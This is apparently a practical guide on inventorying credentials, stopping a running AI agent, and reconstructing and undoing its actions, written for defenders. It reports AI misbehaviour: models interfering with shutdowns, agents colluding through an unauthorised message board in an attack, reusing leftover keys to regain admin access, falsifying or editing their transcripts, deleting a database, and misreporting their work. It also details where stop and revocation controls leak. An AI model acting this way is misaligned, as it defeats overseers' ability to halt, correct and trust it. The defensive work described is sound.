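The two supposedly retired agents are the most urgent because nobody is supervising them. The two on borrowed keys are easy to mishandle because somebody might delete their unused accounts and believe the agents have stopped.

Agents that run under employees' logins may not appear in either total. The company can look for staff accounts that make hundreds of requests a minute or stay active through the night, but it could still miss a slow agent that runs in office hours.

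### Survey evidence on orphaned credentials

An orphaned credential is one that still works although nobody is responsible for it. The best available evidence comes from four surveys that the Cloud Security Alliance conducted with companies selling identity or security products. The surveys measure the conditions in which orphaned credentials arise, but the published results don't include a count of them.

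Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that 68% of respondents had high confidence in their visibility of their agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. The 21% figure for formal decommissioning comes from the same survey, which collected 418 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security sponsored the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

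The title overstates the result, because an agent that a company has discovered is no longer unknown to it. The category is also broad. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026, published by Token Security) counts any "autonomous workflow" created without the knowledge of the security, IT or governance teams. A more useful comparison is between the 52% that had a defined process for creating agents and the 21% that had one for decommissioning them. If companies add agents more systematically than they remove them, orphaned credentials will probably accumulate.

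Shared and borrowed accounts seem to be common. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports on a survey of 228 professionals, which the security company Aembit paid for. 43% said their organisations used shared service accounts for agents, and 31% said their organisations let agents operate under human identities. A third did not know how often their organisations replaced agents' credentials.

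Strata Identity's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents starts with identity governance* (2026) reports a survey of about 285 professionals that the company commissioned. The survey found that 35% relied on shared service accounts and only 21% kept a real-time inventory of active agents. Even with random samples of this size, the difference between 43% and 35% could be due to chance.

According to O'Reilly, 78% of the 383 security leaders in the fourth survey, conducted with Oasis Security, had no formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities.

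These results rely on what respondents knew or believed about their own organisations, and each commercial partner sells products for the problem. The results make it plausible that most companies are bad at retiring agents' access, but they can't show how many orphaned credentials a typical company has. A company would have to find its own number through a reconciliation like the one above.

### One identity and one key per agent

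The six agencies advise developers to give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates. Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket told IT Brew that he recommends a unique key for each agent so that the company can tell which agent is responsible if a key is stuck in a loop and running up charges. Separate keys also let an engineer cut off one agent without interrupting the others, and let investigators tell which agent made a change.

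Suppose the support agent shares its mail token with two programs, which send invoices and password resets. To keep both programs running, the firm has to give each one a new token and test it before cancelling the old one. If that takes two hours per program, the agent, or an attacker with its token, can keep sending email for four more hours. Cancelling the token immediately would stop invoices and password resets for the same period. The mail log may also show all three senders under one name, so staff would have to read the weekend's messages to work out which ones need a correction.

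Separate keys do create more administration. Forty agents that each use six tools would need 240 keys, not counting test copies. Time-limited credentials, which Sherlock recommends, reduce the number that someone has to remember to cancel. Greene has used Infisical, an open-source broker that grants agents access on demand without showing them the credentials. Such a broker's records could supply much of the inventory, but an attacker who took control of the broker might gain access to every tool behind it.

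## Stopping an agent that is running

Once a company knows what its agent holds, an engineer can intervene at six points, none of which is enough on its own to stop everything: the instructions to the model, the harness process, access to the model, the credentials, the network connection, and the work already queued in other systems.

### What each stopping point halts

The simplest way to stop a running agent is to send it a message such as "stop closing tickets", and the model may well comply. But the message reaches the model only when the harness next passes it new input, so an agent waiting for a slow tool call will not respond until that call finishes. Sub-agents and scheduled jobs may never receive the message.

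Agents can also obey the wrong person. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because a stranger told it to. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's. *AI 'kill switch' explained* (Financial Express) reports that some models have interfered with shutdowns in controlled experiments, although this does not show that they would do so in ordinary use. A stop must therefore not depend on the model's cooperation.

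Ending the harness process stops the agent's loop, so that process makes no new tool calls. Many servers restart a failed program automatically, so the engineer has to disable this first or the agent may be running again within seconds. Programs and sub-agents that the harness started may also keep running after it ends.

Cancelling a task through the harness is weaker than ending the process. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all six, at least one kind of tool call could take effect after the calling program had registered the task as cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate worker thread that the cancellation did not reach. Three of those five cancelled cleanly when Khan rewrote the tool so that the main program could interrupt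 it.

Time limits were unreliable too. In three of the six frameworks, a tool call could take effect after the calling program had received a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had taken effect. Khan ran these tests with minimal programs and no model, so they show that late actions are possible but not how often they happen in practice. Ending the whole process also ends its worker threads, but it can't recall a request that the mail server has already received.

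The engineer can instead cut the harness off from the model by cancelling its API key or blocking the address of the model's developer. The agent then can't choose another action. Cancelling the key also stops any copies that use it, including copies nobody listed. However, the model's last response may contain several tool calls, and the harness may still carry out all of them. Some harnesses switch to a second provider when the first fails, so the engineer may have to block both.

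Cancelling credentials blocks the agent at the systems it uses. Once the helpdesk rejects the agent's key, it doesn't matter where the agent is running or whether an attacker has copied the key. The engineer has to repeat this for every system the agent can reach, which is easier if the company has planned for it. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should divide their agents into small groups whose access they can revoke through their cloud platform's existing controls.

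Blocking the network stops every outgoing request from a machine, even requests that use keys missing from the inventory. The agent can still change files on that machine, and sub-agents on other machines keep running. The harness may also save failed requests and send them when the connection returns, so reconnecting the machine just to see what happens is risky.

Nvidia's Sentry, launched in September, monitors agents from hardware separate from the machine they run on. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. This quarantine would not have helped the invoicing firm, because its agent did all its damage inside its boundary.

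Work queued in other systems is easy to forget because the agent's own machine looks idle. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an operator receives a successful reply to a cancellation request, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. A remote worker can still finish the job because its queue had already accepted the message. The reply proves only that a service accepted or attempted the cancellation, the revocation proves only that the issuer no longer honours one token, and the exit proves only that one process ended.

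The engineer therefore has to cancel queued work in the system that holds it. For the support agent, that means cancelling delayed emails, scheduled replies in the helpdesk and the survey planned for Thursday. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that if an agent has sent a payment instruction, the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or can still be stopped.

### Access tokens and the delay in revoking them

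Many tools issue credentials in pairs. The agent sends an access token with each request, and this token expires after a fixed time, often an hour. The harness also holds a refresh token, which lasts much longer and is used only to get new access tokens from the server that issues them. Cancelling only the access token achieves little because the harness will fetch another. If the engineer cancels only the refresh token, the agent may be able to keep using its current access token until that expires.

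How long a revoked token keeps working depends on how the receiving service checks it. Some services check each token with the issuer. Others check locally, accepting a token if its digital signature is genuine and its expiry time has not passed. Local checking is faster and keeps working when the issuer is down, but the service will accept a revoked token until it expires.

Suppose an agent takes 12 actions a minute, and an engineer revokes its access token just after it is issued. If services check tokens only locally, the agent can take up to 12 × 60 = 720 more actions with a 60-minute token, or 60 with a 5-minute token. The average would be about half of each figure, since the engineer is equally likely to revoke the token at any point in its life. Some services also accept tokens for a few minutes after they expire, in case servers' clocks disagree. Five minutes of tolerance would add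 60 actions to each maximum, doubling it for the shorter token.

Short-lived tokens add fairly little load. If forty agents each use six tools, 5-minute tokens require 2,880 renewals an hour, or less than one a second. An outage at the issuer is a more serious problem, because it would stop all forty agents within about five minutes. The invoicing firm could tolerate that, but it might be unacceptable to a hospital that relies on an agent to pass on urgent test results.

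For revocation to take effect immediately, the receiving service has to check the token's status on every request. It can query the issuer or check a list of revoked tokens that the issuer updates at once. It can't reuse earlier results, because a service that caches each result for two minutes would let through up to 24 more actions. It also has to refuse requests when it can't reach the issuer, and close connections that are already open, since some programs present a token only when they connect.

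Finally, the service has to check again before it carries out queued work. Zhu and Wang call this check a fence. In their simulated tests, scheduled work still took effect in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that withdrew the agent's authority only at its source. When the receiving service also had a fence, it refused the same kind of work. The tests support the design, but they involved no commercial services, so they don't show that any vendor offers it.

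*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cites a draft internet standard, Global Token Revocation, that would let a security tool ask an issuer to cancel all of a user's tokens in one request. This would save time in an emergency, but services that check tokens locally would still accept them until they expired.

Deleting a plain API key often stops the agent from using it at once, because the vendor normally looks up the key in its own database on every request. But many keys have no expiry date, so one that the engineer forgets to delete may work for years.

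### Stopping between two linked steps

A fast stop can leave a task half finished. Suppose a billing agent refunds a customer £200 and then marks the invoice as refunded. If an engineer stops it between those steps, the customer has her money but the invoice shows no refund, so an employee who picks up the ticket may send another £200. If the agent marks the invoice first, stopping it between the steps means nobody will send the customer her money, because the invoice already shows a refund.

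Check Point gives other examples in ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, including an interrupted software migration. That could leave some records in the old system and some in the new one, with staff making changes in both. Check Point argues that a kill switch should be the last resort and that steering an agent towards a safe alternative is usually better. The hazard of interrupting an agent is real, although the company has an interest in selling such steering.

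A harness can reduce the hazard by treating linked steps as a unit and checking for a stop order only between units. At 12 actions a minute, finishing a two-step unit takes about five seconds more, which is a reasonable delay when the agent is merely mistaken. If an attacker may control the agent, the engineer shouldn't wait for the unit to finish, because the attacker may have chosen the next step.

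In both cases, somebody should write down the last tool call each running task started and whether the receiving system confirmed it, so that staff know which tasks to check by hand.

### An emergency stop

At 12 actions a minute, every minute of hesitation has a price. Once someone with the authority to do so has ordered the stop, a sensible sequence for an agent on the firm's own server is:

1. Disable automatic restarts and anything that the agent's silence would set off.
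2. Cut the server's network connection, leaving open only the route that the engineers use.
3. Cancel the key for the model, in case copies of the agent are running elsewhere.
4. Revoke refresh tokens, then access tokens and API keys, starting with the systems where damage is hardest to undo.
5. Cancel scheduled jobs, queued work and sub-agents.
6. Copy the harness's logs and memory, then end the process.
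7. Check the other systems' own logs for any sign of continuing activity.

The first step guards against a hazard that *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes. Someone may have configured a program to start a task when the agent's regular signal stops, so stopping the agent starts something new. Lu's solution is to disable that task first. This takes seconds if the inventory lists such triggers. If nobody knows whether one exists, the firm should cut the network anyway and look for the trigger afterwards.

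The engineer should cut the agent's network access before revoking its credentials, because cutting access works even if an access token is valid for another hour. Two people can do both at once. Stopping the harness process can wait, because a disconnected process can do little harm and its memory may contain evidence, but the engineer should suspend it immediately if it is damaging local files. If a vendor runs the harness, the firm should start by blocking the agent's access to the firm's systems while someone calls the vendor.

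*VERA* (2026) explains that cancelling every sub-agent below a stopped agent can cut off shared ones that still have permission from someone else, while cancelling only those one company deployed can miss sub-agents running in another company's systems. It proposes stopping exactly those that have no other source of authority. This is the right aim, but few firms will have good enough records for this in an emergency. Those that don't should stop the shared sub-agents too and accept the interruption.

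The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also advises organisations not to rely on ending the agent's process. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates this interim advice to 20 August 2026 and reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC wants organisations always to be able to halt an agent's activity immediately. The NCSC recommends controls that rapidly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agent and the infrastructure that runs the model.

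The NCSC also recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime and having a proxy add them to requests, so that the agent never sees them, as with Greene's broker. In an emergency, the organisation can then cut off the agent's access at the proxy, even if the token has not expired. Neither measure cancels work already queued in other systems, which the organisation still has to cancel there.

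Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that the UK AI Security Institute carried out an emergency stop in July during a cyber-security evaluation. The institute detected unusual data transfers, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it found no resulting harm outside the test. Even this quick response would give an agent taking 12 actions a minute time for 720 actions, so automatic limits have to take effect before engineers step in.

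Before anyone restarts the agent, the firm should fix whatever made the stop slow or incomplete. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable AI systems. They advise operators to confirm before a restart that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The same check makes sense for a support agent.

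### A planned stop

In a planned stop, the agent finishes its running work before it loses access:

1. Switch off the agent's triggers and send new tickets to staff or to a replacement agent.
2. Let the agent finish the tasks it has started, up to a fixed deadline.
3. Give any unfinished tasks to a named person, with a note of the last completed step.
4. Wait for sub-agents to finish, then cancel or reassign scheduled work.
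5. Move anything that other systems rely on to a replacement and confirm that it works.
6. Revoke the credentials, end the harness process and cancel the key for the model.
7. Check the other systems' logs, as in an emergency.

The firm revokes credentials late because revoking them earlier would interrupt tasks it wants finished. The firm needs a deadline because a support ticket can stay open for days while the agent waits for a customer to reply. Telling the agent to finish its current tickets and start nothing new is useful here. If the agent ignores the instruction, the engineer will still stop it at the deadline. If it starts doing damage before then, the firm should switch to the emergency sequence.

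An addendum to the Australian Government's technical standard for AI, *Decommission*, requires agencies to shut down individual agents securely and to deal with the computing resources they used. Treating these separately is useful because several agents may share a server, and one of them may need to keep running.

### What commercial stop products cover

CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, part of its Falcon Guardian product, acts at some of these stopping points. According to the trade publication DQ Channels, an authorised administrator can stop a running agent, block it from launching again on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cut off its access to the company network. The product records each action in an audit trail.

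DQ Channels reports that CrowdStrike's software currently stops an agent's execution at a gateway, and that ending the agent's process on the machine where it runs is "planned next". The company's launch press release nonetheless claimed that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*.

A gateway can stop only the traffic that passes through it. When CrowdStrike introduced Falcon Guardian in September, SiliconANGLE reported that its AI Gateway was still in pre-beta, with general availability due the next quarter. A buyer should confirm that the gateway is running and that no agent can bypass it.

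The block on relaunching applies only to the chosen machines, so a copy on another machine could still start. SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents* reports that the software inventories agents on Windows and macOS. A firm whose agents run on Linux servers or in a vendor's cloud should ask what the product can detect there. None of the three controls, as DQ Channels describes them, revokes tokens at outside services or cancels work queued there.

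JetStream Security claims that its product can revoke one agent's access while the others keep running, and that operators can reverse the action, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026). The product would be of little use to a firm whose agents share tokens with other programs.

Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than knowing which one to stop, stopping it in time and proving afterwards what it did. This criticism is fair, since neither product would have helped the invoicing firm over the weekend, when nobody had yet noticed the fault.

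### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* defines a stand-down drill as a check that an agent, once told to stop, can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything. The article argues that organisations should not give agents any system access until they are sure of this. This requirement is strict for an agent that drafts replies but reasonable for one that makes payments.

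Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* proposes a practical test for broadband companies. An authorised employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a vendor. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

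The invoicing firm could run this drill on a test copy of its support agent, with the following measures:

| What to measure | Where to look | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the stop order to the last accepted action | Logs of the helpdesk, mail system and administration panel | Within the limit set before the drill |
| Actions accepted after the order | The same logs | No more than the limit for that type of action |
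| Credentials | A test request with each one from another machine | Every system refuses |
| Queued and scheduled work | Queues, schedulers and a test inbox | Nothing runs and nothing arrives |
| Sub-agents and copies | Process lists and cloud accounts | None still running |
| Unrelated automations | Their normal output | No interruption |

The firm should set the limits according to the harm a late action would do. Eurasia Review suggests a similar standard for military systems, that people must be able to interrupt unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires. The invoicing firm might tolerate the 60 late changes to ticket labels that a 5-minute token would permit. It probably wouldn't tolerate one late refund, so the payment system would need immediate revocation.

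The drill also has to last long enough. Ten minutes without activity proves little if an access token lasts 60 minutes, or if the harness retries failed requests every half hour. To test a weekly job, the firm can schedule a harmless copy to run an hour after the stop order.

Whoever checks the results should use records that the agent can't alter. If some records are missing, Zhu and Wang would class the result as indeterminate and would not count it as a success after a timeout. The firm should likewise withhold a pass until it has the evidence.

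At least one drill should take place at a weekend, without warning. In a list of readiness questions, the security training organisation SANS asks whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday, how long an organisation would need to replace every credential, and when it last did this for real rather than on paper.

Groups of agents need a separate drill because one agent can hand over a task while another is stopping. Zhu and Wang point out that two systems can both report empty queues while a message is travelling between them. The firm can catch this by counting handovers and arrivals. If the agents handed over 40 tasks during the drill and the logs record only 39 arrivals, the group has not passed until someone finds the missing task.

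The drill should also check whether agents communicate in ways that nobody designed. During the Hugging Face incident in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, according to an investigation cited by Homeland Security Newswire. About 700 of them joined the attack. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed this communication.

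The firm should run two drills for a group of agents. In the first, it stops one agent and checks that the others neither take over its cancelled work nor lose access that they hold independently. In the second, it stops the whole group at once and has staff answer the tickets by hand for an afternoon. Managers who doubt that the staff can cope will hesitate to order a real stop.

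## Reconstructing what the agent did

Once the support agent has stopped, the invoicing firm needs a list of what it did over the weekend. The best source is an action record, a log of every tool call with its target, the target's prior state and the result. Many firms will have to assemble one from several logs, because agent frameworks often do not record which effects an agent has caused, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

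### What to copy before clean-up begins

Repairs destroy evidence. Reopening a ticket can overwrite the time of its last change and the name of whoever made it, and rebuilding a server wipes the agent's temporary files. Before anyone repairs anything, an engineer should copy:

- the instructions, code and model version in use when the fault occurred
- the harness's logs, the agent's memory, and any queued or scheduled work
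- the affected tickets and accounts as they are now, including changes that staff and customers have made since
- the audit logs of the helpdesk, mail system and administration panel, which the vendors may delete after a fixed period
- a list of the agent's credentials, showing what each one permits and who granted it, but not the secret keys themselves

The copies belong in storage that neither the agent nor the people doing the repairs can alter. Some repairs can't wait for all this. If a payment reminder is due this afternoon, staff can copy that one account and fix it straight away.

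This kind of care helped the investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered that its agents had been keeping files in an outside storage account, and arranged to preserve the files before removing them. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after it was broken into, which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same incident.

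Leaving the originals in place would have been a mistake. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI evaluation found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable cache and used it to regain administrator access.

### What an action record contains

This is a complete entry for one call, in which the support agent switched off a customer's payment reminders:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 20418 |
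| Time | Saturday, 14:07:31 UTC |
| Agent and version | Support agent, with Friday evening's instructions |
| Acting for | The customer who opened ticket 48213, under the authority of the head of support |
| Login | The agent's own key for the administration panel |
| Tool | "Update account" |
| Target | Account 1127 |
| Arguments | Payment reminders: off |
| Prior state | Payment reminders: on, seven days after the due date; account revision 88 |
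| Result | Accepted; account revision 89 |
| Repeat key | Ticket 48213, account 1127, reminders off |
| Information used | Ticket 48213; record 20102, a note in the agent's memory |

The version shows which actions the agent took under the faulty instructions and which it took before the edit. Firms will most regret omitting the prior state, since the harness has to read it just before the call and nobody may be able to recover it later. The revision numbers help staff notice later writes, meaning legitimate changes that someone else has made to the same item since. If the agent's change produced revision 89 and the account is now at revision 91, somebody has changed it twice since.

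"Acting for" should name everyone who passed on authority. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that a record showing only the last identity in the chain can't establish whose authority the agent acted under.

The repeat key identifies calls that are attempts at the same action. Ordinary programs can derive this key from the request because they send an identical request when they retry. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent's model writes a new request each time, so a retry may not match the original. For example, an agent might email "your problem is fixed" and, when it retries, "we have resolved your issue". A key that combines the ticket, the target and the type of action would connect the two emails. It would also connect emails that the agent had good reason to send separately, so a person should read both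 before calling one a duplicate.

The last field connects an action to the information behind it. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's outside commitments must remain traceable to the stored information that authorised them. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes a sample log entry that links a tool call to its session, the agent's plan and the permission token. With such entries, an investigator could find every call that used a particular token after the plan changed.

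A record this detailed is a privacy risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a complete log may contain personal data and the contents of access tokens, which makes it attractive to attackers, and recommends redacting sensitive inputs. Passwords can be redacted, but staff can't restore a setting if its prior state has been redacted. The firm should encrypt the prior state instead and limit who can read it.

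### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own record may do so, even without an attacker's help. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had solved their tasks, so they looked for ways to edit or delete their transcripts. Some learned to run one command while the transcript showed another. METR found this kind of falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

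The harness or a gateway should therefore write the record and store it where the agent has no access. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the harness keeps its audit logs outside every store the agent reads and writes. This separation may fail if the agent can run commands on the harness's own server, so the harness should immediately send each entry to another machine, using a key that can add entries but not change them.

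Tallam also proposes signing each entry and linking it to the previous one with a cryptographic fingerprint, so that deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain. Detecting the removal of the most recent entries requires a separate copy of the latest fingerprint. These measures can't recover a deleted entry or correct one that was false when the harness wrote it.

The record should include calls that failed or that another system refused. A refusal usually leaves nothing to undo, but it shows what the agent was trying to do. If the payment system refused six refunds, staff should check whether the agent then credited those customers some other way.

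The harness should log each call before sending it and add the result in a second entry. If the server crashes between the two, staff will find a call with no result and know to check it. Otherwise, a gap in the log could mean either that the agent did nothing or that the logging failed. Tallam insists on distinguishing the two, since an investigator who mistakes a logging failure for inaction will underestimate the damage.

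### Why the agent's account is only a lead

The quickest way to learn what an agent did is to ask it or read its own summary. This may point to changes that investigators might otherwise miss. If the agent reports that it "also updated two related accounts", somebody should check those accounts.

The agent's answer may also be wrong. After a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database in 2025, it wrongly told the user that the database could not be restored. Wang and colleagues describe another case, from a simulated software company, in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Someone reading those reports would conclude that the agent had only waited, and would not learn that it had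 renamed its account and never changed the name back.

An item should therefore be marked as confirmed on the repair list only when a record outside the agent's control supports it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends never writing "verified" without stating who or what did the checking and on what evidence. "Closed by the agent, according to the helpdesk's audit log" is a good entry.

### Comparing the agent's record with other systems' logs

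The helpdesk, mail system and administration panel normally keep audit logs of their own. An engineer can reconcile each one with the agent's record in four steps:

1. Export every entry made under any login the agent could use, from before the fault until well after the stop.
2. Convert all times to one time zone and correct for any difference between the clocks.
3. Match entries by request number or, where there isn't one, by target, type of action and time. Compare the contents as well.
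4. Investigate everything left over on either side.

Suppose the agent's record shows 302 requests to close late-payment tickets over the weekend, and the helpdesk's log shows 300 closures under the agent's key:

| Result in the agent's record | Requests | Closures in the helpdesk's log |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 296 | 296 |
| Timed out | 4 | 3 |
| Refused | 2 | 0 |
| No entry | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **302** | **300** |

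If staff had relied only on the calls marked as accepted in the agent's record, they would have missed four tickets. The closure with no entry deserves the most attention because it may mean that a test copy was using the live key or that someone tampered with the record.

Matching is more reliable when every system uses the same reference number. In Tallam's design, each system that carries out part of a decision issues its own signed report with that number, so an investigator who has only some of the reports can tell which are missing. Tallam tested the reconstruction method on a thousand synthetic workflows, without a live agent, and it never excluded an action that had occurred. A firm with gaps in its records can still narrow down what the agent could have done by checking its permissions. If the agent's key could change account settings but not delete accounts, the missing entries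 can't include an account deletion made with that key.

The other systems' logs have gaps too. A helpdesk may record that someone updated a ticket but not keep the old text, and some systems do not log what a user reads.

Hugging Face used both kinds of log after July's attack. The company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions. Investigators recovered these from a sandbox the agent had used and compared them with the platform's own logs. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI models helped reconstruct the events in hours instead of days. The commercial models the company tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model on its own servers. Firms should have such a model ready before an incident.

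However, AI models can fill gaps in the evidence with guesses. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two models the logs of agents working in a simulated bank. The agents had cited their sources by labels such as "in-3". In one test, the researchers withheld the table that linked the labels to documents. Anthropic's Sonnet model still named a source in 26 of the 28 cases that could not be settled without the table. Twenty-two of those answers were correct, which makes the problem easy to overlook, because a correct guess looks the same as a finding. The firm should preserve any such table and have a person or a simple matching program check whatever the model reports.

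### Actions that are hard to attribute

When an agent works through an employee's account, the other system's log may show only the employee's name. The token may not help much either, because Tallam notes that standard methods for acting on someone's behalf identify the original person but not the chain of programs in between. The engineer has to look for other differences, such as the network address or the application that made the request. Suppose 12 account changes appear under the head of support's name on Sunday. Eight came from the agent's server, three came from his laptop, and one has no address. Staff should ask him about the last one and leave it alone until they know whether he made it, because reversing a legitimate change would do new damage.

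When several programs share a key, the engineer has to identify the agent's actions by ruling out those of the other programs. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential for an internal software repository, so the credential alone could not identify an agent. If the support agent shares its mail token with the programs that send invoices and password resets, the engineer can rule out every message that appears in those programs' own logs. The agent probably sent the rest.

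A sub-agent's changes may be recorded in a different log, possibly at another company. Each sub-agent's entries should include the number of the call that started it. The engineer can then search for delegated tasks with no later entries and request the missing logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping these records coherent.

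The agent's record will never include what automations inside the other systems did in response to its actions. For example, the helpdesk may have a rule that cancels a follow-up call whenever a ticket closes. If the agent closed the ticket, the helpdesk's log would still attribute the cancellation to the rule. To find these effects, the engineer can list the rules triggered by each type of action the agent took, then search the log for what those rules did to the affected tickets.

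If a call timed out, its outcome is unknown until someone checks the receiving system. Nobody should repeat the call to find out, since that might, for example, send a second refund. Khan's tests showed that an action can take effect after the caller has received a timeout, so one early check isn't enough. The engineer should check again after the longest delay the system allows, and mark the action as unknown if the evidence is still missing.

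### Tracing consequences forward

Some of the agent's later actions will have relied on earlier bad ones. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' actions, explains that a log in time order isn't enough to find them. An investigator also needs a graph that shows which action used the result of which. Here are five of the support agent's actions for one customer:

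```
A: saves note ──┬──> B: closes ticket ──────────┬──> D: emails customer
                └──> C: switches off reminders ─┘

E: changes currency
```

According to the note (A), late-payment complaints need no action. The agent relied on this note when it closed the ticket (B) and switched off the reminders (C), and it then sent an email describing both changes (D). The customer had requested the currency change (E) in another ticket, and that change used none of the other results. A, B, C and D therefore need review, while E should stand.

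Investigators rarely start at A. If the customer complains about her missing reminders, they start at C, and tracing forward from C finds only the email. They have to trace backward to the note first, then forward along every branch. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) describes security investigators tracing similar graphs backward to the cause and forward to its effects.

The error that caused a failure may have occurred well before the failure became visible. Wang and colleagues examined 88 failed runs in which people had already marked the decisive mistake, and in 37 of them the original error came before the marked one. Across all 95 runs in their sample, the median path from the original error to the visible failure had five recorded links. An AI model did the annotation, and the tasks were mostly research questions and programming, so these figures are only a rough guide for a support agent.

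The links can be uncertain, because a harness can record what the model had read before it acted but not which part influenced its choice. If the agent read its whole memory before every action, the graph would connect the bad note to every later action, including E. Security investigators call this problem dependency explosion. *SherAgent* (2026) identifies it, along with missing log entries, as a main cause of failed investigations into attacks. The firm can label each link as recorded or possible, and have a person review the actions connected only by possible links. For the currency change, the reviewer could resolve the uncertainty in a minute by reading the customer's request.

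Tracing is much slower when the log describes the agent's activities only in general terms. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a false research report because of a poisoned document. The log pointed to the agent's document collection but did not record individual function calls, which left 1,518 places in the code where the false content could have entered. Checking them by hand would take hours. The paper's tool, Origin, found the correct entry point in all eight incidents studied, but it covers only applications in which the program fixes the order of steps, not agents that choose their own next action.

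Cai and colleagues also point out that the poisoning and the harm often happen in separate runs. The support agent might have saved its note weeks before it first wrongly closed a ticket, so the engineer should search the record back to when the note was created and check every later action that used it.

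## Sorting the agent's actions by whether they can be undone

The invoicing firm now has a list of what its support agent did over the weekend, and staff have to decide what to do about each action. Before they start repairs, they can give every action a reversibility class, a label that records whether anyone can undo it, how, and who has the power to do so. They will then know how many of the actions can be undone and how many they can only apologise for.

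### Testing the requirements for exact restoration

Exact restoration must meet all three of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements: a full record of the prior state, existing authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. An audit log may supply only the prior state. For example, it can show that reminders were on last Friday, but it doesn't give the reader authority to switch them back on.

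Suppose the agent edited a private file of reply templates. The technician can undo the edit completely by restoring the file if the harness copied it beforehand, the technician can write to the folder, and nobody outside the firm has seen the new version. Without that copy, the firm would have to use a backup that may lack recent work by staff. If only the head of support can write to the folder, the technician needs his help. If the agent has already pasted an altered template into a reply, a customer has seen the change, and restoring the file won't undo that.

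Reopening a closed ticket may not undo everything that the closure changed. Any support employee can reopen the ticket, and the helpdesk keeps its history, but that history may leave out some effects, such as a follow-up call that an automatic rule cancelled. The customer may also have seen the closure and paid an accountant to sort out the problem, in which case reopening the ticket won't return her money.

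An email sent to a customer is very hard to undo. The firm has a perfect copy of the message, but undoing the email would mean making it as if the customer had never received it. Nobody at the firm has the authority to delete messages from her mailbox, and she may have already read this one.

### The five classes

Waghmare and Sufi's scale runs from R0 to R4. They designed it for deciding whether an agent should ask for approval before it acts.

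| Class | Meaning | Example for the support agent | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Looking up an account | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements | Editing a private template after saving a copy | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Booking a courier with a £10 cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
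| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing a customer's access to her account | Ask every time |
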